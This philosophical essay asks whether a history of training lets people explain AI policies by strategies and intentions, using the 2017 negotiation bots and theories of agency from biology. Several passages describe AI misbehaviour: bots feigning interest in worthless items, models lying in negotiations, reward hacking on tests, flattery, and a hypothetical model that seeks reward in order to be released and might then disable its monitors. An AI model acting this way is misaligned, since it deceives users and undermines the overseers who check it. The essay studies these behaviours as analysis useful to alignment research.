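# Whether training by selection justifies explaining AI policies by strategies and intentions

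## What is being asked, and the three kinds of explanation

Modern AI systems get their behaviour from training. Engineers choose a measure of success, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside a neural network (its weights), and behaviour that scores well replaces behaviour that scores badly. The process resembles evolution by natural selection, in which the traits of organisms that leave more offspring become more common. Biologists often explain evolved behaviour as if the organism, or even the gene, were an agent pursuing a goal, which is called agential thinking. Many people who write about AI similarly describe a trained model as playing a strategy, wanting reward, or trying to deceive. The question is how much of that vocabulary a history of training justifies.

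### The negotiation bots of 2017

An early case comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), which describes bots that haggle in plain English. Two parties must divide a shared pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each has a private list of values for the items, under which the whole pool is worth 10 points. The lists overlap enough that the parties can't both score 10. If they fail to agree, both get zero.

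The bots learned in two stages. Paid online workers first held 5,808 negotiations with one another, and a network learned to imitate them. This imitation bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The team then had one copy of it negotiate against another in 4,086 simulated conversations. An algorithm adjusted the first copy's weights according to the points it earned, while the second copy's weights stayed frozen. The strongest version also ran a search that the engineers had programmed by hand. Before each turn, it drafted ten messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best expected score.

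In one published dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to this version, while four books and a ball were worth nothing. It first offered the ball in return for everything else, and the human partner refused. The bot then asked for only the hats, the human accepted, and the bot finished with 10 points to the human's 6. Lewis and colleagues reported "numerous cases" of this kind but gave no count and did not compare how often the imitation bot did the same. In their account, the bot was feigning interest in a worthless item so it could "compromise" later, and the agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

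Calling the bot's behavior "feigning" already explains it. A neutral description is that the bot requested items that were worth nothing to it in an early message and gave them up in a later one.

### Policies, rewards and selection

Training changes a policy, the rule stored in the weights that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For the negotiation bot, the situation is its list of values plus the conversation so far, and the action is the next word. A reward is a number that scores the result, here the points from the final deal.

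The usual method for adjusting weights is gradient descent. Engineers define a measure of error. The procedure uses calculus to find how much a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Repeated many times, these steps turn a network with random weights into a useful one. In the imitation stage, the error was large when the network gave a low probability to the words that people had written. Today's large language models go through a similar stage on a far larger scale, called pretraining, in which they learn to predict the next word in a text. Later training therefore starts from a policy that already has many human habits. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what models pursue, argues that those habits still strongly influence current models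 after further training.

Reinforcement learning rewards a policy for what it does, rather than giving it correct answers to copy. The 2017 team used a policy gradient method, which shifts the weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Each word the bot wrote received a credit of γ^(T−t) × (r − μ), where r is the bot's score in that conversation, μ is the running average of its past scores, T is the length of the conversation, t is the position of the word, and γ is 0.95. Suppose the bot scores 10 when its average is 6. The last word gets a credit of 4, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.4. The update makes a word more probable in that situation if its credit is positive and less probable if it is negative. The calculation doesn't represent why the conversation went well, so a request for worthless books becomes more probable if conversations containing it tend to score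 above the average.

Selection in general requires variation, inheritance and differences in success, and training has a counterpart to each. The policy is probabilistic, so the bot negotiates differently from one conversation to the next. The weights carry over from each update to the next, and some ways of negotiating earn more reward than others. The fit is loose in places, since training revises a single network, which leaves no offspring. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) defends the idea that selection can occur within one lifetime, drawing on theories of Darwinian selection in brains. It also lists variation through replication among the preconditions of evolution, and denies that an evolutionary explanation alone can capture what makes something an agent.

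### Three explanations of one tactic

One explanation for why the bot asked for the books is that asking for them is a good move in this game. The partner cannot see the bot's values, so the demand looks like a real claim and dropping it looks like a concession that deserves something in return. This strategic description treats the policy as a strategy in a game with payoffs, and it would hold equally for a person, a bot or a lookup table. People use a similar tactic. *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy* (O'Connor and Carnevale, 1997) studied negotiations in which both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, and found that in 28% of them participants pretended otherwise to gain concessions on other issues. Biologists who use game theory likewise need no theory of the players' minds to ask whether a rare alternative could displace a strategy once it is common (if none can, the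 strategy is evolutionarily stable). In *PieArena* (2026), where current language models negotiated against one another, models that lied more than their opponents tended to take a larger share, by an average of 3.23 percentage points for each unit of difference in lie rate. This is a correlation, and it does not explain how any of the models came to lie.

A selection explanation adds a claim about history: the bot asks for the books because similar requests led to above-average scores during training, and the updates made them more probable. That could be false even if the tactic is excellent. The bot might have copied the tactic from the human dialogues, although Lewis and colleagues thought the workers were generally honest. The programmed search is a more serious alternative explanation. The bot in the published dialogue used it, and the team pointed out that a deceptive message may be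 improbable under the imitation policy but still lead to a high reward, which is what the search looks for. So in the best-known example of a bot that "learnt to deceive", a good part of the deceit may come from a planning routine that was not trained.

Newer experiments give selection explanations firmer support. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that language models trained for their own payoff bargained harder and became less honest, whichever side they were trained to play. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that language models often concede within a few turns or reveal their private price limits. It trained a buyer using rewards based on outcomes that a program can check. The buyer went through four phases, including a temporary deadlock, and ended up making aggressive opening offers backed by persuasion over several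 turns. In both cases, behaviour changed after training on a known reward, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a historical claim.

An intentional explanation appeals to the system's own goals and beliefs. On this account, the bot wanted the hats, expected its partner to believe it wanted the books, and asked for the books in order to mislead. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) interprets the 2017 result this way, describing the bot's "deceptive plan" to feign interest and later pretend to compromise. But its definition of deception requires only that a system systematically cause false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, and the paper says that the system need not literally have beliefs or goals. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intention aside and, citing work on animal signals, considers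 the effect on the receiver and the benefit to the sender. Under definitions like these, the bot can deceive without meaning to, so calling its behaviour deceptive does not settle whether the intentional explanation is right.

Ward and colleagues propose an account of what intention adds, which *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarises. An agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another, so that some alternative would have served just as well had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the human would believe that the bot valued the books whatever the bot wrote. If the bot would then be just as ready to send a different opening message, it sent the original message partly to create the false belief. A bot that only had a habit of opening high would still ask for the books. Lewis and colleagues did not make this comparison,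 so their transcripts are compatible with either explanation.

Each explanation assumes more than the one before. The strategic description requires only the payoffs. The selection explanation also requires a particular causal history, and the intentional explanation requires goals and beliefs that currently affect what the system does. A system could have goals without any history of selection, for instance if an engineer programmed them in. But with trained policies, people usually add the intentional explanation to the selection explanation, and often treat the reward as evidence for the goal.

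### Three tests

Whether an explanation is justified depends on what it gets right, and there are three things to check:

- **Prediction within training:** does the explanation predict what the policy does in the range of situations that training covered (the training distribution)?
- **Prediction beyond training:** does it predict what the policy does in situations outside that range?
- **Inner causes:** is it true of the processes inside the system that produce the behaviour?

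The negotiation bots show how the three kinds of explanation can lead to different predictions. The strongest version averaged 8.3 points to 4.2 against the frozen imitation bot it had trained with, as all three would lead us to expect. Human partners were outside the training distribution. Against them, its lead shrank to 4.6 points to 4.2, and 57.2% of its negotiations ended in a deal, compared with 76.5% for the imitation bot. The version with reinforcement learning but no search averaged 4.3 points against humans, less than the imitation bot's 4.7. Lewis and colleagues traced the failures to hard bargaining. The bots tended to rephrase the same demand repeatedly, which worked better on the frozen partner than on people, many of whom preferred zero points to giving in.

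A selection explanation accounts for this fairly well after the fact, because the bots kept doing what had been rewarded in training, but it did not predict which habits would carry over to human partners. If the bot wanted points, one might have expected it to soften when a human was about to walk away. A defender of the intentional explanation can reply that the bot wanted points but wrongly believed that people yield as the frozen partner did. That may be so, but anyone free to adjust both the goal and the belief can fit almost any behaviour once it has happened. The intentional explanation gains support only if someone specifies the goal and the belief first and then correctly predicts a new case.

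This problem is older than AI. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare current research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee Nim and found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting the signs. He also asked whether the animals had merely learned that a flurry of signs brought food or tickles sooner. In effect, he proposed a selection explanation for behaviour that others had attributed to a grasp of language. Summerfield and colleagues do not rule out scheming in AI systems, but they want researchers to test simpler explanations like this before writing that a model knows or intends something.

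The test of inner causes is harder to apply, because a system can display the right information without using it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models information about what the other side in a negotiation wanted. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their written reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals, and the final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers. Someone reading that reasoning would credit the models with beliefs about the other side, but the outcomes suggest that these beliefs, if they were beliefs, had little effect on the bargaining.

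Philosophers disagree about how much this test should count, and Park and colleagues set out the two main positions. On a dispositional view, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, so a system that reliably behaves as though it had a goal meets most of what having a goal requires. A representational view also requires inner states that carry content and cause the behaviour. Successful prediction is therefore strong evidence of a goal on the dispositional view, but a representationalist will still want evidence about the system's internal states.

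### Why the answer matters

People explain AI systems in terms of intentions largely to predict what a model will do in situations it wasn't trained on. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on motivations, argues that quite different motives can produce the same top-scoring behaviour in training. One model might pursue reward for its own sake. Another might have a long-term aim and seek reward because scoring well gets it released into the world with influence. A third might have a collection of narrow drives that happen to score well, such as flattering the user or writing code that returns the expected test answers. Once released, the model with the long-term aim might disable the systems that monitor it, while the model with narrow drives is unlikely to carry out such an unprecedented plan competently. The consequence for safety testing, according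 to *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations*, is that training could improve a model's results on alignment evaluations without changing its motives.

Forecasts of this kind need more than observed behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even in unscripted scenes. The audience learns little from the performance about what the actor will do after leaving the stage. The same doubt applies to much of the evidence for bad motives in current models, which comes from fictional scenarios that researchers wrote.

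*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" in a more modest sense, to mean a model of the system's inputs and outputs that helps predict its decisions. This doesn't imply that anything inside the network resembles a motive. The term is meant to pass the tests of prediction without having to pass the test of inner causes, but the two probably can't be separated so completely. If two policies behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards, something inside them must differ, whether or not it deserves to be called a goal. Reward cannot have decided between them, because both earned the same, so even a complete record of what was rewarded would not show which policy the developers had got. The other influences the essay considers include habits left by pretraining and a possible tendency of training to favour simpler or faster computations.

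## When biologists may speak of agents and goals

Biologists have long faced a version of the problem that trained policies raise. Natural selection shaped the cactus, and a cactus makes no plans, yet biologists find it useful to ask what its spines are for and what the plant gains by growing them. Philosophers of biology have proposed conditions under which this way of speaking is sound, and some are exact enough to apply to a neural network.

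### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended explaining a thing's behavior by its beliefs and desires without first settling what is inside it. He called this method the intentional stance, and *Agential thinking* (Veit, 2021) quotes his instructions for using it. We first decide to treat the object as a rational agent. We then work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

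Suppose someone playing a chess program leaves a queen undefended. An observer who has never seen the code can predict that the program will take the queen by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. The method is quick because the observer works out the program's beliefs and desires from what a rational player ought to believe and want. It is unreliable when the object isn't rational in the relevant way. For example, a creature that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking of outcomes for an observer to reason from.

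Dennett thinks that whether something is an agent depends only on how useful it is to treat it as one. This applies to thermostats and adult humans alike, though they differ in complexity. He repeated the point in a review exchange about a book by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011, *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*), arguing that a good Darwinian shouldn't look for a sharp line between genuine beliefs and "as if" beliefs, any more than for one between reptiles and mammals.

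He also claims that evolution produces reasons that no creature needs to represent, which he calls free-floating rationales. A cuckoo lays its egg in another bird's nest, and the newly hatched chick, still blind, pushes the other eggs over the edge. The reason is that the foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo chick. The chick doesn't know this reason, and neither did any of its ancestors. Chicks that pushed out the eggs survived more often, so the behaviour spread. A biologist who works this out has learned why the behaviour exists without finding a belief or desire in the chick.

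A free-floating rationale is therefore a selection explanation stated in terms of reasons. (Some philosophers go further and hold that a history of selection can give inner states their content.) The sentence "the chick pushes the eggs out to get more food" can express either the rationale or an intentional explanation, and the two lead to different predictions. In a nest where food never ran short, a chick that wanted food and understood the situation might leave the eggs alone, while a chick with only the habit would still push them out.

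### Okasha's two types of agential thinking

The philosopher of science Samir Okasha examined the practice in his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*. His main distinction, as Robert Wilson explains in a review of the book, is between two types of agential thinking. In type 1, a biologist treats the products of natural selection, usually organisms, as agents, for example by describing spines as the cactus's strategy for surviving among grazing animals. In type 2, the agent is the process of selection itself, as when people say that Mother Nature chooses the best traits and discards the worst. Okasha defends type 1, within limits, and thinks that type 2 often misleads.

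Three kinds of biological fact can support type 1: goal-directed behaviour, flexibility and adaptation. Goal-directed behaviour tends towards an endpoint and corrects for disturbances on the way. A flexible organism behaves differently as its surroundings change. An adapted organism has traits that give it an advantage and that evolved for that reason. A bacterium that swims towards oxygen, and turns when the oxygen moves, shows all three. Cactus spines are an adaptation but don't show flexibility, since a cactus doesn't raise them when a goat comes near. Genes show neither goal-directed behaviour nor flexibility, so only adaptation can support talk of selfish genes.

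None of these facts is psychological, so a biologist can report them without supposing that the organism mentally represents its goal, although students of animal behaviour often use "goal-directed" for behaviour that results from such a representation. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes that use from the evolutionary biologist's habit of treating organisms as if they had goals. His defence of type 1 also doesn't need the stronger claim that organisms have a power of self-determination that goes beyond mechanism and natural selection. *Biological agency* rejects that claim as theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology.

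### Unity of purpose

Okasha adds a condition he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal, normally the organism's own fitness (roughly, its success in leaving offspring). He models this condition on human agency. We can explain people by their aims because their motives mostly fit together, both at any one time and over the years that a project takes. If half of a person's movements served one plan and half served an opposing plan, we could not usefully say what the person wanted. Okasha argues that a biologist can likewise treat an organism as an agent only to the extent that its traits work together.

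Biologists may speak of a cactus as an agent with goals, at least when explaining its spines, because its parts all serve its survival and reproduction. Spines protect the plant, roots supply it with water, and flowers spread its genes.

Treating the organism as the agent fails for a trait found in many flowering plants. Some plants that would normally produce both pollen and seeds produce no working pollen, because certain genes in their mitochondria (the parts of the cell that release energy) prevent it. In most plants, mitochondria are inherited through the seed and not the pollen, so producing pollen does not pass on a mitochondrial gene. If suppressing pollen leaves the plant with more resources for seeds, the gene spreads, even though the plant can no longer father offspring. Male sterility makes no sense as a goal of the plant, but Okasha points out that it does make sense as a goal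 of the mitochondrial genes, since it helps them reach future generations. He uses such conflicts to decide when to stop treating the organism as the agent and look at its genes instead.

The condition concerns why the traits evolved, so a biologist cannot check it just by observing that an organism behaves coherently today.

### Why selection does not aim at fitness

Okasha distrusts type 2 because it encourages people to see selection as leading to ever fitter and finally perfect organisms. If selection reliably maximised fitness, the picture of Mother Nature as a careful chooser would at least lead to correct predictions. He therefore examines the main attempts to prove something of the kind, including Sewall Wright's image of populations climbing a landscape of fitness, R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection and Alan Grafen's more recent work on organisms as maximisers.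 Each depends on assumptions that don't always hold. Okasha concludes that no theorem shows that selection maximises fitness in general, so anyone who claims that a trait is well adapted needs evidence about that trait.

A small example shows how selection can lower fitness. Suppose that animals meet in random pairs. A helper gives up 1 unit of fitness to provide its partner with 3, a free-rider provides nothing, and everyone starts with 10. In a population of helpers, each animal ends up with 10 + 3 − 1 = 12. A lone free-rider among them gets 13, so free-riding spreads. It keeps spreading, because at every stage a free-rider does 1 unit better than a helper who meets the same mix of partners. Once the helpers have gone, everyone has 10. The fitter variant won at each step, and average fitness fell from 12 to 10. (Elliott Sober has studied related gaps between what evolution favours and what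 a deliberating agent would choose.)

Fisher's theorem still holds in this example, but it covers only part of the change in average fitness. It equates the rise in average fitness due to selection with the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation that genes contribute independently of one another. Variance is never negative, so this part of the change can't lower average fitness. Average fitness can still fall overall because, on the standard modern reading, "due to selection" excludes any change in the animals' conditions, including the behaviour of other animals. When a free-rider replaces a helper, the population keeps the 1 unit that the helper would have given up, which the theorem includes, but loses 3 units of help, which it leaves out.

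The biologist Andy Gardner thinks that this criticism misses what the theorem is for. *The agent concept is a scientific tool* (Gardner, 2019) argues that the theorem is important because it identifies the agent as the individual organism and the agent's goal as maximising its fitness. Where relatives interact, a modified theorem changes the goal to inclusive fitness, which also counts the organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction. Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher, and *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit, 2021) quotes this reply with approval. The two positions are partly compatible, because the mathematics could pick out the most useful goal to assume, as Gardner argues, without showing that organisms come close to achieving it, as Okasha points out.

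### Does talk of agents mislead biologists?

Godfrey-Smith is more suspicious of describing evolution in terms of agents and goals. In the 2009 book that Dennett reviewed, he called this agential view "something of a trap". He argued that people are very good at thinking about other people's plans, and find it hard to stop once they apply that skill to evolution. A story about a hidden agenda is more satisfying than a list of causes. He borrowed Richard Francis's phrase "Darwinian paranoia" for the tendency to see reasons, plots and strategies behind every evolutionary outcome.

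Psychologists have found that people are tempted to see intentions in things that have none. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed adults a short film of two triangles and a circle moving in and out of a larger shape with a door-like opening, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions. Veit cites this experiment in support of Godfrey-Smith, along with the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's practice of lecturing with an orangutan puppet that audiences cannot help treating as aware. Such evidence shows that a description in terms of goals can feel right when there are no goals, but not that biologists who use such descriptions get their biology wrong.

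Dennett pressed that point in his review. He had expected many examples in which talk of agents had misled researchers or blinded them to a simpler truth, but he found none in the book. He also pointed out that Godfrey-Smith used the language himself, in phrases about "reproductive interests" and ways of "dealing with this problem". In his reply, published in the same exchange with Dennett and colleagues, Godfrey-Smith conceded those two phrases but classed others, such as one process suppressing another, as ordinary talk about causes. He admitted that he had not compared the good and bad results of the method. He said that no argument from principle can refute someone who defends it purely as a working habit that has proved useful.

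Godfrey-Smith did offer a theoretical case, taken from a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli, in which the habit could lead to a wrong answer. Dennett holds that biologists should always ask who benefits. A biologist who asks this about altruism may conclude that help that disadvantages the helper can survive only if some underlying selfish entity, such as a gene, benefits through its copies in other bodies. In the counterexample, organisms reproduce asexually and may carry either of two genes, A and B. Each gene makes its carrier produce a useful chemical for its neighbours, to its own disadvantage, and having both genes is fatal. Carriers of A always meet carriers of B, and organisms with neither gene meet only each other. Help from carriers of A therefore never reaches another carrier of A, and the same goes for B. Both genes still spread, because the pattern of meetings brings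 helpers together, whereas anyone looking for a gene that helps its own copies would expect altruism to die out.

A defender can say that this is just reciprocity, with A and B as partners. Godfrey-Smith answers that "partnership" adds nothing true to the statement that A and B meet and each benefits from the other. His example is effective against the claim that altruism must have a selfish beneficiary, but it is weaker evidence that agential thinking does damage in practice, since he names no biologist who drew the wrong conclusion.

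Veit set out to supply the missing examples. His main one concerns the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. In a beaker of broth, some mutants produce a glue that keeps daughter cells attached to their parents. Making the glue takes resources, but it lets the cells form a mat across the surface, where they can get oxygen. Further mutations then produce cells that get the oxygen without making glue. As these multiply, the mat weakens and collapses. Biologists called the glueless cells cheats, which made them sound like a problem that any evolving group would have to solve.

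Paul Rainey and Benjamin Kerr suggested in 2010 that the cheats might also save the group, because they can leave a doomed mat and start a new one. Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues tested the idea in 2014 and found that groups were fitter in a life cycle that used cheats than in one that purged them. Veit's second example is a strain of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, that could survive starvation only by exploiting its neighbours. In the laboratory it brought down the cooperation it depended on, then mutated into a type that no longer needed a host and outcompeted the others. The biologist Corina Tarnita concluded from such cases that researchers should replace "cooperators" and "cheats" with "producers" and "non-producers".

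These cases are the best evidence on Godfrey-Smith's side, but they show less than Veit wants them to. He infers that the word "cheat" held researchers back, largely on the grounds that the alternative looks obvious in hindsight, and he has no direct evidence that anyone dismissed the alternative because of the word. He also acknowledges that it is unclear whether the mistake was to think in terms of agents at all or to give these cells the wrong role. Rainey's hypothesis works well in terms of agents, with the mat as an agent that reproduces through the glueless cells. The examples support the narrower warning that a word carrying a moral judgement can make one hypothesis about a behaviour seem natural and others absurd.

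Gardner defends agential thinking as a way of building models. He points out that every model contains falsehoods, and that biologists accept models of rabbit populations that allow fractions of a rabbit. Someone who wants to predict how a trait varies needs to know its best value in each set of conditions, and "best" has no meaning without an agent and a goal. The biologist can then compare the optimum with data from different species or populations. The biologist need not believe that any actual trait is at its optimum, but must choose the right agent, since an individual and its group may have different interests and therefore different optima. Where their interests coincide exactly, as in a group of clones, the two choices give the same predictions, and Gardner regards both as equally valid.

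This is a good answer to the charge that biologists treat a metaphor as fact, because a model that predicts variation can turn out to be wrong. But it does little to answer Godfrey-Smith's worry about interpretations that biologists construct when they already know the outcome and need only find an agenda that fits it.

Wilson raises a difficulty for Okasha's condition. If unity of purpose means that every trait evolved for the organism's fitness, probably no organism has it, since many species carry genes that gain at their carrier's expense. If the condition allows some conflict, then a conflict no longer forces biologists to switch from organisms to genes. Wilson suggests that one could say the plant tolerates its male sterility, or has decided on the whole to put up with it. He makes a similar point about red fire ants. Workers with one version of a gene kill queens that lack it, apparently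 recognising them by smell. Biologists often treat this as the strategy of a selfish gene, but whole ants do the killing, and Wilson sees no need to look below the ant for an agent. He adds that people also have many conflicting motives, and we still explain them by their goals.

Wilson is right that unity comes in degrees, but his redescription of the plant also shows why the condition matters. Saying that the plant "puts up with" sterility keeps the plant as the agent but gives no reason to expect sterility. The mitochondrial genes do give a reason, because they are inherited through the seed. As a system's traits come to serve different ends, a single goal predicts less and less, even if there is no exact point at which the system stops being an agent.

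### Applying the conditions to a trained policy

"The model does what raises reward" is a type 1 statement, since it concerns a product of training. "Training wants a reward-seeker" is type 2, and it is misleading for much the same reason as talk of Mother Nature. No update compares finished models and picks the one with the best motives. The mistake is easier to make with training than with evolution because engineers do want something from training and choose the reward accordingly. Their wishes explain the choice of reward, but the update depends only on the reward's numerical value.

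The type 1 statement also needs care, because people use it to make two claims. One is the historical claim that selection explains the behaviour. The other is the forecast that the model will do whatever would raise reward in a new situation. Adaptation supports only the historical claim. A cactus in a greenhouse keeps its spines, although no animals graze there. The forecast also requires evidence of goal-directed behaviour, such as a model changing its methods when the usual ones stop earning reward. The negotiation bots of 2017 did poorly by this standard, because they kept repeating their demands to human partners.

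Gardner's method suggests a modest use of type 1 that avoids the forecast. A researcher can assume that a policy is an agent pursuing reward, work out how its behaviour should change as the reward changes, and then train several models to check. *Used Car Salesbots?* reports harder bargaining that fits this pattern. Such a result supports using the assumption to predict the effects of training, whether or not the models want anything.

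Unity of purpose is harder to assess, because developers commonly train a language model on several measures of success in turn. The first is next-word prediction, where the error for each word is −log *p*, which grows as *p*, the probability the model gave to the correct word, falls. Every update serves to reduce this error, so the model's traits are in a sense almost perfectly united by the goal of accurate prediction. But the model learns to continue both a prosecutor's speech and the defence's reply, and these share no purpose apart from matching the text. On Okasha's condition, one could at most treat the model as an agent that predicts, and the aims of the characters it imitates would not count as its own.

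Even the phrase "an agent that predicts" is misleading if it makes readers imagine someone who would do anything to be right. A person who badly wanted to predict a conversation correctly might steer it towards an easy topic. During this stage of training, the next word in the text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so no update favours a policy for making its surroundings more predictable.

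In the next stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to predict which answer people will prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the score that this network gives. A common version maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, where β sets the strength of the penalty. This favours both answers that people like and habits that the model already had. People like answers that are accurate and answers that agree with them, but when a user is mistaken, no answer can fully satisfy both preferences. Candour and flattery may each have raised the score in different conversations. They serve the same goal if that goal is a high score, but conflict if it is to help the user.

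The simplest reward is for passing tests. The model writes a program, a computer runs the tests on it, and the model earns a point if the program passes. A skill for solving the problem and a trick for detecting what the tests expect can both survive, because both earn the point. Again, the traits that survive are unified around the measure, but they may not be unified around the purpose for which the engineers chose it.

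A model that has gone through all three stages therefore has traits with different histories. In biology, by contrast, a trait's function may change many times, but the measure is usually fitness throughout. The model's disunity is more like that of an animal whose ancestors adapted to one habitat after another, and which still has habits suited to each, than like male sterility. Mitochondrial genes have their own route into the next generation, and so their own kind of success, whereas all the weights in a network carry over together from one update to the next. On the strict reading of Okasha's condition, such a model is not an agent with a single goal. On Wilson's looser reading, it might be one to some degree, which researchers could try to measure.

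Researchers could test this with tasks on which the stages of training favour different answers. Suppose a user asks for a function that calculates sales tax and supplies a test with an arithmetic mistake. Next-word prediction favours the function that programmers usually write, which fails the test. Human preferences probably favour an answer that points out the mistake. Training on tests favours code that returns the test's wrong figure. A model that followed the same measure across hundreds of such conflicts would have more unity than one whose choice depended on the wording of the request. Researchers can also save a copy of the network after each stage and run the same tasks on every copy to see when a behaviour first appeared. Biologists can rarely check the historical part of the condition so directly, because they mostly have to reconstruct a trait's history from living descendants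 and a few fossils.

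## Whether a training history can give a model reasons

Okasha gives conditions under which biologists may treat an organism as if it had goals. Some philosophers go further and claim that a history of selection can give an inner state a real meaning, so that explanations in terms of beliefs and desires are literally true. Dennett makes a weaker claim with his free-floating rationales, since no creature has to represent them. If learning, like natural selection, can give inner states meaning, training might do so too, and a model could have reasons of its own.

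### How selection could fix what a state means

A belief is about something, and it can be wrong. Philosophers use "content" to mean what a mental state is about, and they want to explain content without presupposing a mind. The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) illustrates a problem with this proposal using the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. Under the proposal, her state would mean "cat or small fox", because either can cause it, and she would not be mistaken.

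Teleosemantic theories use functions to explain how a representation can be mistaken. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped earlier animals to survive and reproduce. The philosopher Karen Neander therefore defined a body part's function as whatever parts of that type did that contributed to the ancestors' fitness and caused natural selection to favour the genes for them. On this account, a heart too damaged to pump still has the function of pumping. Similarly, an inner state can have the function of indicating that a cat is present even if it sometimes does this badly.

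Ruth Millikan argues that a signal's content depends on what its receivers do with it. *Teleosemantics*, a chapter by David Papineau, illustrates this with monkeys that run into trees when they hear one alarm call, look up for another and look down for a third. These responses protect them from leopards, eagles and snakes, so the calls mean leopard, eagle and snake. The analysis also applies to signals within a single animal. When something small and dark moves past a frog, its visual system produces a signal and its tongue shoots out. This response helped ancestral frogs only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's theory the signal means "frog food here".

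Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. Frogs' eyes have never detected nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for detecting it. It favoured eyes that responded to small, dark, moving things, so on her account the signal means that something small, dark and moving is present.

A reason for acting also requires a desire. Papineau holds that a desire is for whatever effect selection or learning favoured it for producing. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition under which acting on the belief would satisfy the desire. On this view, a state inside a trained policy could count as a desire for some outcome if training kept the state because it brought about that outcome.

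### Dretske on learning and instinct

Something can have a meaning that doesn't help explain its effects. When a soprano's high note shatters a glass, the words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have shattered even if they had meant something else. Fred Dretske, who used this example in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), asked when the meaning of an inner state helps explain what an animal does, and answered that this happens through learning.

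Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains the idea with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at various things, finds the pellets palatable, and comes to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske's conditions are that the state is correlated with a feature of the environment, that the animal learns to produce the movement when in the state, and that it learns this partly because of the correlation. If the state had occurred at random, pecking in that state would not have reliably brought food, and the bird would not have learned to do it. A pellet coming into view triggers the movement, but the state now causes pecking partly because it indicated red pellets while the bird was learning.

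Dretske thinks instinct is different. The scarlet gilia is a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, so something inside it must track the season. Selection explains why such plants are common. But an individual plant changes colour because of the genes it inherited, and would do so even if the season had stopped mattering to its survival.

The contrast depends on a claim that Elliott Sober defended in 1984. Suppose a school lets children into a classroom only if they can read at a certain level. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read at that level, but it doesn't explain why any particular child can, since each learned from parents or teachers. *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* describes the corresponding view of evolution, on which selection changes how common a trait is in a population but doesn't produce the trait in any individual.

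Neander objected that selection works in steps. Suppose that an improved eye needs two mutations, and that the first begins in one animal in a million. If selection spreads it to the whole population, the second mutation becomes about a million times more likely to arise in an animal that already has the first. Selection then helps explain how animals with the improved eye came to exist. Defenders of Sober's view can accept this and still deny that selection explains why a given animal has the eye. They argue that if selection had gone differently, that animal would never have been born, so it would not have had a worse eye.

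Dennett raised a more basic doubt about Dretske's contrast, asking why only learning should count if evolution or an engineer could set up the same connection between state and movement. Butlin replies that without a requirement of learning, thermostats and gilia plants would count as agents, but he accepts that the requirement needs a fuller defence. It does, because that result would not trouble someone like Dennett, who thinks thermostats and people differ only in complexity.

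### Which side gradient training falls on

Gradient training resembles the bird's learning more than the gilia's evolution, because it changes one network through many updates. The negotiation bot that at first gave in too easily was the same network that later bargained hard. If it had earned points for something else, it would have come to behave differently. Sober's argument therefore gives no reason to deny that training explains the traits of an individual model.

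Choosing among finished models does not explain why the chosen model behaves as it does. If a company trains ten models and releases the politest, the choice explains why the public received a polite model, but only that model's own training explains why it is polite.

The comparison with the bird is weaker at the start of training. The bird already has a visual state for red pellets, and learning connects it to pecking. A network with random weights has no useful states, so the updates must form each state and its use together. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues more generally that teleosemantics explains what states mean in a system that already uses them in an organised way, but not how the system comes to be organised. Later stages of training fit Dretske's picture better because pretraining has already given the network usable states.

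### Butlin on agents and instrumental value

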